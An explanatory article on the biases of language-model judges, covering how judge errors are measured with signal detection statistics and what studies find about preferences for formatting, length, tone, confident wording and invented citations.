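# Biases of language-model judges, and how to choose which errors to tolerate

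## What is a language-model judge, and what counts as a bias in one?

A language-model judge is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that assesses another model's output. It reads an answer, an essay, a computer program or the record of an AI agent's actions and returns a verdict. It is also called an autograder, verifier or overseer, and researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Developers use judges because models write far faster than people can read, and because open-ended questions seldom have a stored solution that a simple program could check answers against. Like human graders, judges make mistakes, and many of these reflect a bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction, such as by favoring longer answers.

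### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which a model takes the material to assess, joined to a context, and generates an evaluation. The context is mostly the prompt, with its instructions, criteria and scale. The evaluation can be a number, a choice, a label or a sentence of criticism. The procedure doesn't give the model the right answer unless someone writes it into the context.

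In a *pairwise comparison* the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one. Many prompts also allow a tie, and some distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. In *single-answer scoring* the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, perhaps from 1 to 10, or from 1 to 5 on each of several qualities. In the *accept/reject* format the judge sees one answer and a criterion, and replies yes or no. The criterion might be whether an article supports a sentence or whether an agent finished its task. A developer can combine the verdicts on a checklist of such criteria, called a rubric, into a finer score.

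Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of models, so ten models make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each answer on its own avoids this growth, but the scores can miss small differences and may drift when someone replaces the judge model. In any format, the prompt can include a reference solution, which helps most when the question has a definite answer.

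### Where the practice came from and what it is for

Zheng and colleagues named the practice of using a language model as a judge and were the first to study it systematically, though others had tried it before. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, with those of 58 expert-level human raters. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans themselves.

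Researchers adopted language-model judges quickly. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a language-model judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% used human evaluation. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked the judge against human evaluation.

Two of the main uses of judges are ranking models and checking a model before release. To rank models, a judge compares or scores their answers to the same questions, and the totals become a leaderboard. As an example of a pre-release check, in 2026 Anthropic put its Claude Mythos 5.1 model through about 4,100 simulated sessions, and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, scored its conduct on several dozen dimensions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that such scores are generally not directly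 comparable with those in earlier cards, because graders, policies and datasets change over time.

The remaining use is in training, where a judge can supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kind that received higher rewards. *MatrixReward* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The model in training writes eight answers to each query, a larger model judges them, and the same larger model then scores the trained model on four public benchmarks. A bias in that judge would affect both the training and the evaluation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) avoids this overlap by reserving a stronger grader for the final evaluation.

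### Counting a judge's errors

We measure a judge's errors against a verdict we treat as correct, called the *gold label*. It comes from human experts or from a mechanical check, such as running a program's tests. Suppose a judge in the accept/reject format sees 100 answers, 60 of which are good by the gold label.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 54 | 6 (false rejections) | 60 |
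| Bad answers | 12 (false acceptances) | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The *base rate* is the true share of good answers, 60%. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, 54 out of 60, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of bad answers that it rejects, 28 out of 40, or 70%. A *false acceptance* is a bad answer that the judge accepts, which happened for 12 out of 40, or 30%. A *false rejection* is a good answer that it rejects, which happened for 6 out of 60, or 10%.

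*Youden's J* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which gives 0.60. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0, whether it tosses a coin or accepts everything. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show why the number matters for comparing models. If a share x of a model's answers is truly good, the judge will report a pass rate of

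reported rate = sensitivity × x + false acceptance rate × (1 − x).

Here that is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66, as in the table. The slope of this line is J, the sensitivity minus the false acceptance rate. J is 0.6 here, so two models whose true pass rates differ by 10 points will appear to differ by 6.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 82% in the table, but it depends on the base rate. If only 10 of the 100 answers were good, a judge that rejected everything would be 90% accurate and useless. The judge in the table would accept 9 good answers and 27 bad ones from that batch, so three quarters of the answers it accepted would be bad, even though its sensitivity and specificity had not changed. Collot and colleagues give a real example, in which 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the responses that broke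 no rule. A second judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge had higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most responses broke no rule, but the first had higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, because it caught more of the violations.

### Bias and noise

The judge in the table wrongly passed 12 answers and wrongly failed 6, so it overstated the pass rate by 6 points. If it had made 9 errors of each kind, the pass rate would have been correct despite the same number of wrong verdicts. Errors that offset one another are *noise*, and judging more answers or repeating the runs reduces their effect. *Bias* is the net error in one direction, and averaging does not reduce it. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency in this sense, as the judge's average total minus the gold total.

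However, a judge can produce a wrong pass rate without favoring either verdict. A judge that erred at random on one answer in ten would turn a true pass rate of 90% into 82%, because there are more good answers to misjudge than bad ones.

A judge can give the same verdict on a case every time and still be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five models review restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one. The models also saw customer reviews that exposed the violation. Each model judged each case three times. Two versions of Claude Opus changed their decision between runs in about 1% of cases, compared with 16.8% for the least consistent model whose figure the paper reports. Yet when the reviews weren't labeled with the restaurant they described, the two Opus models wrongly rejected between 22% and 37% of the correct recommendations,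 depending on the version and on how much explanation came with the answer. A majority vote over repeated runs would have corrected almost none of these errors. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) likewise cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with those of a panel of human raters.

Whether an error acts as bias or noise also depends on what one averages over. A judge that favours the answer shown first is biased in any single comparison. If the order is random across thousands of comparisons, that preference adds noise to the ranking without favouring any particular model.

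### Correct by which standard?

The right verdict, as recorded in a gold label, can be either the one people prefer or the one that is true, for example that a proof is valid, that code runs, or that a source supports a summary. Much of the disagreement about judges is about which of these two standards applies.

In the 2023 study, high agreement with human preferences did not guarantee correct grading. GPT-4 matched human preferences slightly better than humans matched each other. But on ten mathematics questions, each shown in two orders, it called an incorrect answer correct in 14 of 20 cases. In one elementary example, it could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answer it was grading misled it. The mathematics sample is tiny, and the model has long been superseded.

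Human labels can also be systematically wrong. *Averaging Bias* (2026) looks at faithfulness, which requires the source to support every sentence of a text. Under a strict reading, one unsupported sentence makes the whole text unfaithful. People's labels for whole texts were more like an average of the verdicts on each sentence, so a long and mostly correct text could pass with an error in it. A judge that applied the strict rule would agree less with those labels and look biased toward rejection, even though it would be more accurate by the strict definition.

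A judge that prefers neat formatting exactly as often as people do is unbiased relative to human preference, but it is biased relative to the truth if the formatting leads it to choose wrong answers. A claim that a judge is biased is therefore incomplete without a stated standard.

### Discrimination and threshold

Two judges can reject different numbers of good answers for different reasons. One may be unable to tell good answers from bad, while the other may tell them apart well but apply a stricter threshold for acceptance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers, separates these two causes.

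Picture the judge's evidence in favour of an answer as a number. Good answers tend to produce higher numbers than bad ones, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts whatever falls above a line. *Discrimination*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two groups in units of their spread. The *threshold*, or criterion, written c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

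d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

When acceptance is the positive verdict, H is the share of good answers the judge accepts, and FA is the share of bad answers it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is about 0.52, and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Shares below one half mirror these values with a minus sign, so z(0.3) is about −0.52. The value of c is negative for a lenient judge and positive for a strict one.

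Take the judge from the table and a stricter colleague, and give both the same 100 answers.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted (H) | 90% | 70% |
| Bad answers accepted (FA) | 30% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| c | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Youden's J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reported pass rate (true rate 60%) | 66% | 46% |

The two judges are equally good at telling the answers apart, but their reported pass rates differ by 20 points. Moving the line would make either judge match the other, whereas raising d′ requires a more capable judge or better evidence. J depends on d′ and, to some extent, on where the line is. With the same d′ and the line exactly at the midpoint, J would be 0.63.

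Real models show the same pattern. Dong and colleagues compared how two small models decide whether to call an external tool, which is not a judging task but is also a yes/no decision. The models had nearly the same average of sensitivity and specificity (0.65 and 0.64), but the first rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while the second called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

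The formulas assume that the evidence for good and bad answers is equally spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a variant for unequal spreads, which can estimate their ratio from a judge's confidence ratings. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite, so researchers apply a small correction.

Some studies count *rejection* as the positive verdict, usually because they think of the judge as a detector of faults. Chen and colleagues do this, so their "hit" is a bad answer rejected and their "false alarm" is a good answer rejected. In the violation example from Collot and colleagues, a "false positive" is likewise an innocent response flagged. Switching the convention swaps sensitivity with specificity and reverses the sign of c, but leaves d′ and J unchanged. A c of −1.58 in Chen and colleagues' results therefore describes a very strict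 judge, not a very lenient one. The signal detection literature also often uses "sensitivity" as a name for d′.

### The basic test for bias

Experimenters usually test for a bias with a controlled pair. They keep the content of an answer fixed, change one feature that ought not to matter, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. If it changes consistently in one direction, the feature is the cause. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies this design to many features, with 500 examples for each type of bias.

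Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of whether judges prefer padded answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and put the rephrased list before the original. Two of the three judges preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4, the third, did so 8.7% of the time. As a check, all three declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so the preference came from the padding.

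Chen and colleagues applied the same logic to accept/reject verdicts. They kept the recommendation and evidence fixed and made only the accompanying account of how the assistant had reached its answer more elaborate. The share of correct recommendations that one judge wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Across all five judges, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 but d′ did not fall (2.42 before, 2.68 after), which indicates that the threshold changed.

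Keeping everything else fixed is hard. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) tests for a style preference by putting a bullet mark in front of one copy of a factual answer, and finds that the result depends on the answer's length. Zheng and colleagues could not settle whether judges favour their own writing, because they had no easy way to rephrase an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. When the standard is human preference, people also have to judge the same pairs. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language-model judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time and humans about 50%. The human figure is needed to measure how far the judges' preference departs from what people want.

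We can use a controlled pair to test a judge for bias without a gold label, as long as we are confident that the two versions deserve the same verdict. But to find out whether a judge is too lenient, we have to know which answers were bad.

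## Do judges prefer a style of answer over its substance?

Judges often choose by style when two answers have the same content, but strong judges seldom do when one answer is clearly right and the other clearly wrong. In controlled tests, several judges usually chose a formatted answer over the same answer in plain prose, and some chose a longer answer that added no information. But on school mathematics problems, recent models almost always chose a correct answer in plain text over a neatly formatted wrong one. Most real comparisons fall between these cases, and the effect of style then depends on how much the answers differ in quality and how easily the judge can detect the difference.

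### Style and length bias in five judges

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured style bias, length bias, position bias and self-preference in five judges of the 2025 generation before comparing ways to correct them. Soumik used 50 questions, ten each from mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing, with one pair of answers per question for each bias. A style pair presents the same content in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type) and in plain prose. A length pair contains a short answer and a longer version meant to elaborate without adding facts. A position pair repeats one answer word for word, and a self-preference pair contains one answer from Gemini and one from Claude. The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie, and Soumik treated a tie as the right verdict for all 200 pairs.

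The score for each bias is

bias = P(judge prefers the target) − P(judge prefers the other answer)

where the target is the markdown version, the longer version, the answer shown first, or the answer from the judge's own model family. A score of 0 means no lean in either direction, and +1 means that the judge chose the target every time. Ties count toward neither side. A score of +0.76 could therefore come from choosing markdown in 88% of cases and prose in 12%, or from 80% markdown, 4% prose and 16% ties.

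In the original style pairs, the markdown version always came first, so a preference for the first answer would have looked like a preference for markdown. Soumik later ran the same 50 pairs in the opposite order and averaged the results. The bullet-mark test in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* uses one fixed order, so it can't separate the two preferences. Soumik also added 100 self-preference pairs and 25 pairs that set a full answer against a truncated copy, for a total of 375.

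| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Full answer preferred to truncated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

If two models gave answers of equal substance and only one used markdown, then by these figures the one using markdown would win by 76 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and by 10 with GPT-4o. Position bias was 0.04 or less in all five judges. Soumik calls style the dominant bias, which is true of four of the five judges, but Llama scored slightly higher on length than on style.

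With fifty pairs, a score near zero has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how many verdicts are ties. The slight preferences of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for shorter answers could therefore be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between those two judges and Llama.

### Length or completeness?

A judge that prefers longer answers may value completeness, since a longer answer often covers more. To separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness, Soumik combined the length pairs, also called expansion pairs, with the truncation pairs. In an expansion pair, the short answer averages 64 words and the long one 178, and the extra words are mostly filler. In a truncation pair, the longer answer is better because it is a full answer, averaging 485 words, while the shorter one is only its opening, cut at the end of a sentence to about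 40% of the length.

| What the judge values | Choice in expansion pairs | Choice in truncation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | Longer answer | Full answer |
| Completeness only | Tie, or the shorter answer | Full answer |
| Neither | Tie | No consistent preference |

In a truncation pair, a judge would choose the full answer whether it preferred length or completeness. Expansion pairs can distinguish the two preferences. But a judge that shows no preference on expansion pairs might be indifferent to how much an answer contains, which the truncation pairs are meant to rule out.

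Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o fit the pattern for completeness, since they had little or no preference for filler and nearly always chose the full answer. Llama and the two Gemini models favored longer answers even when the extra length added nothing. Completeness seems to affect their choices too, because they favored the long answer much more strongly when it contained more, even though it was about 2.7 times as long as the short one in both kinds of pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, favored the long answer by 0.40 in the expansion pairs and chose it every time in the truncation pairs.

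In some of the expansion pairs, apparently 16 of the 50, the intended expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored each verdict by actual length, so in those pairs a preference for the longer answer was a preference for the original rather than for padding. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote all the filler, and padding by people or other models might have a different effect.

### Why length bias changes direction

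How developers trained a judge partly explains its preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which are trained to give an answer a single score that can serve as the reward in training. One older reward model did no better than chance at preferring correct answers to wrong ones when answers had their original lengths, but it usually preferred the correct ones when they were verbose. Several newer reward models penalized verbosity. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and this correction could go so far that the models preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

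What an answer's length indicates also varies by task. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that attributes the higher win rates of longer answers mainly to the information they contain. Results in *JudgeProfile* (2026) fit this account. Greater depth or elaboration predicts which of two answers a judge will prefer about 65% of the time, but greater verbosity does so only 58.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

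In mathematics, length is a poor sign of quality, because a long derivation can still end in the wrong number. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a verbosity test on 500 grade-school mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 94.0% of cases, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in 95.0%, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B in 76.4%. All three had the same task and instructions, so the gap comes from the judges.

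A figure for length bias means little without a description of the test that produced it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, the set of two-turn questions from the 2023 study that named the practice, and the largest length bias it found was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. The paper warns against generalizing from this, because it used one set of instructions and one fixed way of measuring differences in length. Such values are also not on the same scale as Soumik's. Some researchers take the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and subtract its accuracy when the better answer is shorter, whereas Soumik counted preferences in pairs that ought to tie.

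### Does formatting help the reader?

Headings and bullet points can make an answer easier to use, so a judge that prefers them may be right to do so. The breakdown by topic in Soumik partly supports this. On mathematics questions, the style scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were both +1.00. On creative writing they were +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose, with a score of −0.45. Judges responding to usefulness would produce roughly this pattern, since a numbered layout helps readers more with a calculation than with a story. However, each score is based on only 20 verdicts.

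To test the objection, Soumik asked two people to choose between the markdown and prose versions in 30 of the style pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%, which was close to the human figure. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it chose prose only 3% of the time and declared ties in the rest, whereas the people declared no ties.

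This is a weak sample of human taste. One of the two annotators, Soumik, knew the purpose of the test. The two agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%. The paper gives a margin of error of 13 points either way, but that treats the 60 verdicts as independent, although both people read the same 30 pairs. It also doesn't account for how far these two people differ from readers in general. The Gemini models and Claude would still be well above a true human rate of 70%, but a rate of 85% would remove most of the gap.

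Larger samples suggest that people do like formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had 300 participants compare answers with and without list formatting, with three votes on each of 100 pairs. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, the lowest rate of the five features tested. Since the models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, the human majority must usually have chosen it too. In a sample of the data used to train those models, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. The language-model judges in the study differed most from human preference on length and vagueness.

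Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, offer a much larger sample. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the site, added answer length, headings, bold type and lists to the statistical model that turns votes into ratings. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports coefficients from a later version of that statistical model of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. Voters tended to choose longer answers, and formatting had a small additional association with winning. These are correlations, and the longer answers may often have been better.

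In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared human choices with GPT-4's. In about 50,000 human votes, 7.6% of winning answers contained bold type, compared with 4.5% of losing ones. When GPT-4 judged a different collection of answers, the figures were 32.1% and 9.3%. GPT-4 also favored emojis and links, while people did not. In a more direct test, GPT-4 Turbo preferred answers with bold type 89.5% of the time, with ties counted as half.

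People probably also prefer formatted answers to some degree, and the evidence doesn't show how much stronger the preference is in judges. Part of a style score like Claude's +0.68 may therefore be legitimate if the standard is human preference, but all of it is bias if the standard is content alone.

### Fluency and tone

Polished English appears to matter less than markdown. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write two versions of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. One version had the wide vocabulary and varied sentences typical of native English writers, and the other had the narrower range typical of non-native writers. Both were grammatical, and automated checks indicated that they preserved the scientific content. Six language models then reviewed one version at a time and rated it from 1 to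 10.

The native-like version received the higher rating between 0.9 and 1.3 times as often as the other, depending on the reviewer, and none of the differences was statistically significant. To check whether reviewers could tell the two versions apart, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to linguistic style, and the ratio rose to between 2.2 and 6.8. These models could therefore detect the difference, but it had little effect on the ratings under ordinary instructions. In the text of their reviews, however, the reviewers praised the presentation of the native-like versions slightly more often and criticized it slightly less.

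This finding doesn't extend to papers with grammatical mistakes, which the rewriting rules excluded. Rating one paper at a time on a ten-point scale is also less likely to reveal a slight preference than comparing the two versions directly. Five of the six reviewers gave both versions of a paper the same rating more often than they rated either one higher.

The evidence on tone is thinner. In *JudgeProfile*, greater friendliness predicts the preferred answer 64.3% of the time and greater enthusiasm 63.0%, slightly more than formatting (61.2%). Friendly answers may also be more helpful, so these figures don't isolate the effect of tone. Yin and colleagues used 500 science questions in which a positive tone favored an incorrect option, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct option 86.4% of the time. Some of its errors may have come from not knowing the science. The paper gives no score for the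 same questions in a neutral tone, so it's unclear how many errors tone caused.

### When the better-looking answer is worse

Tests that compare answers with equal content can reveal a judge's preference for a style, but not how often that preference leads it to choose a worse answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* introduces a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, that measures this. It starts with pairs in which human annotators preferred one answer. For features such as formatting and tone, a language model removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one, while keeping the rest of the content. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better, which left about 300 pairs each for length and formatting and about 400 for tone. The score is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change.

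| Judge | Length | Formatting | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 22.3% |
| Auto-J-13B (fine-tuned as a judge) | 73.8% | 61.9% | 32.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to formatting than to length, while o4-mini was more vulnerable to length, so a judge that is rarely biased by one feature may still be biased by another. The paper covers 18 judges and 12 types of bias, and proposes a training method to reduce these biases.

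These rates overstate systematic bias, because an inconsistent judge will change some verdicts after any rewrite. Across all 12 types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong in 384 of 4,504 cases and from wrong to right in 291, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5-Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, a fall of about 22 points. Much of what the benchmark records for the strongest judges is therefore noise, though the net effect was still statistically significant.

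To make the difference in quality clear, Yin and colleagues took 500 mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They put the correct one in plain text and gave the incorrect one headings, typeset equations and a boxed result. In one example, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The plain answer correctly gives 490 fruits in total, and the elaborate one gives 290. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution in 97.6% of cases, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. The paper gives no result for the same solutions without the formatting, so formatting may not have caused all 12 of Claude's errors.

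This is compatible with Soumik's finding that Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown. The answers in Soumik's style pairs differ only in style, so even a mild preference can decide the verdict. When one answer has the right total and the other a wrong one, the judge has a much better reason to choose, and the same preference would rarely change the verdict. JudgeBiasBench falls between the two because its better answers are the ones people preferred, and the gap in quality is often smaller than between a right and a wrong answer. Formatting overturned 12% to 22% of the correct verdicts of the four strongest judges in the table.

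The studies differ in more than the size of the gap. In their standard prompt, Yin and colleagues tell the judge to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias, and they don't allow a tie, whereas Soumik's baseline prompt is minimal. The models are also newer. Neither study ran the same judges on both kinds of pair, so it is unclear how much each difference contributes.

A judge that has trouble checking answers can also let style outweigh correctness, even when one answer is much more correct than the other. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images. The more informative answer was the right choice in 68% of the pairs, so a judge could have scored 68% by always choosing it without looking at the image. The tested judges were right more than 65% of the time, but on data rebalanced so that the more informative answer was wrong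 half the time, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

Creative work may contain no error for a judge to find. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared the choices of 14 language models with human preferences on subjective writing. On average, the models agreed with people 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Results varied widely by genre. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched the human choice for 72.0% of poetry pairs but only 21.7% of scriptwriting pairs.

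Asking for separate scores doesn't reliably separate style from substance. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges rated answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and were told not to mix the criteria. For most pairs of criteria, the correlation still exceeded 0.93. Some correlation is expected, since a better model may be better in every respect. But when the scores are this close to interchangeable, a high mark for correctness is weak evidence that the judge assessed correctness separately from style. The four judges were older or relatively small models, so the result may not hold for the strongest current ones.

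## Do judges give too much credit for confidence?

Confident wording alone now rarely leads a strong judge to choose a wrong answer if it knows the facts. In one 2026 test, invented sources misled the same judges much more often. Judges and reward models also tend to give lower scores to answers that admit doubt, even when those answers are right. Many scoring schemes add to this penalty by giving no points for "I don't know".

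### Wording, authority and claims of checking

An answer can convey confidence through assertive wording ("it is definitely 53") rather than hedged wording ("I think it's 53, but I'm not sure"). It can also do so through signs of authority, such as citations, names of institutions and quotations from experts, or through a claim that someone has checked the work, for example that the writer ran the code and every test passed.

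Judges should treat assertive wording, citations and claims of checking differently. Assertive wording may show how sure the writer was, but it gives no information about the subject. A citation is a factual claim, and the answer deserves credit for it if the source exists and supports the answer. The bias is giving credit for a source that may not exist. A claim to have checked something describes what the writer did, and a judge with access to the same files can repeat the check.

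A judge may defer to someone else's verdict even when it repeats the check itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that used tools to inspect the same database migration. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had also received a false verdict from a supposed expert who had screened the run beforehand. That judge failed the run and scored it 0.70, while the other scored it 0.99. This is a single example, and the false verdict made the judge too strict.

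### Hedged answers lose credit

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled test of how expressions of confidence and doubt affect judges, using the EMBER benchmark described in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They used the 20 strengthening phrases and 20 hedges that earlier research had found most often in language models' output, such as "very confidently" and "I'm not sure". GPT-4o added the phrases to existing answers without changing the content, and people checked the results.

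In the question-answering part, the judge was given a question, a reference solution and one answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The 2,000 answers came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing. Since the judge had the reference solution, the wording of an answer should have made no difference. The table shows the results for GPT-4's 844 correct answers. The *verdict-switch rate* is the share of verdicts that changed, in either direction, when a hedge replaced the plain wording.

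| Judge | Plain answers accepted | Strengthened answers accepted | Hedged answers accepted | Verdict-switch rate for hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 19.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 3.2% |

Llama-3-8B rejected about half of the correct answers once they contained a hedge. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for these answers fell by 19 percentage points, but it fell by only 6.6 points for New Bing's correct answers, so the size of the effect depends on the answers as well as the judge. GPT-4 Turbo did not penalize hedging in GPT-4's correct answers.

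Hedging also made GPT-4o reject more of GPT-4's wrong answers, lowering its false acceptance rate from 17.9% to 11.4%. In signal detection terms, its criterion c rose from −0.27 to +0.29, so it went from lenient to strict. It also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, with d′ falling from about 2.4 to about 1.8, although there were only 156 wrong answers to measure this on.

People didn't react this way. Nine annotators judged 100 of the items, with three annotators for each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% on both the plain and the strengthened answers, and 87.0% on the hedged ones.

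The other part of EMBER has 823 instruction-following items, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the correct one had a hedge. Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, which is worse than chance. The verdict-switch rates were 5.6% for GPT-4o and 30.8% for Llama-3-8B.

All five judges chose the correct answer less often when it had a phrase expressing confidence and the incorrect answer was plain. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 93.3% to 90.9%. The cause may be awkward wording rather than confidence, since one of the strengthened answers reads "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds".

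Lee and colleagues then had Llama-3-70B compare GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when both models wrote plainly, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers, a drop of 35.8 points. The same judge had lost only 16.5 points of accuracy when it chose between a right answer and a wrong one and the right answer was hedged. Here both answers could be right, or both wrong, so the wording had more influence on the judge's choice. Formatting also matters most when two answers are close in quality.

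### Tone and invented authority in newer judges

The five judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. To test newer judges, Yin and colleagues built two benchmarks of 500 items each from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of misconceptions. A language model rewrote the right and the wrong answer to each question.

Each item in the confidence benchmark was meant to pair an assertive wrong answer with a hedged right one. One wrong answer reads, "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." For the authority benchmark, the rewriting added invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answer and left the right one plain. One wrong answer cites an invented 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that phones die if charged past 100%. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer under a standard prompt. Guessing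 would give 50%.

| Judge | Confidence benchmark | Authority benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 51.0% |

Claude chose the assertive wrong answer 5 times in 500 and the wrong answer with invented authority 106 times. Gemma did no better than chance on authority. Lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the main cause of the authority errors, because both benchmarks draw on the same collection of questions, and Gemma usually chose the right answer when the wrong one was only more assertive. Adding a warning about authority bias to the prompt corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors, so Claude probably knew the right answer in many of those cases.

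The benchmarks, like the formatting test from the same paper, have no control with unedited answers. The answers were also rewritten unevenly. The right answer about hair and nails contains no hedge, while a right answer in the authority benchmark ends with "not totally sure though". Hedging probably doesn't explain the authority errors, since it did little damage in the confidence benchmark. A few items are also debatable. One asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism confirmed, and the answer marked wrong names the link that this fraudulent, now retracted paper reported. A judge could choose that answer because it addresses the question more directly.

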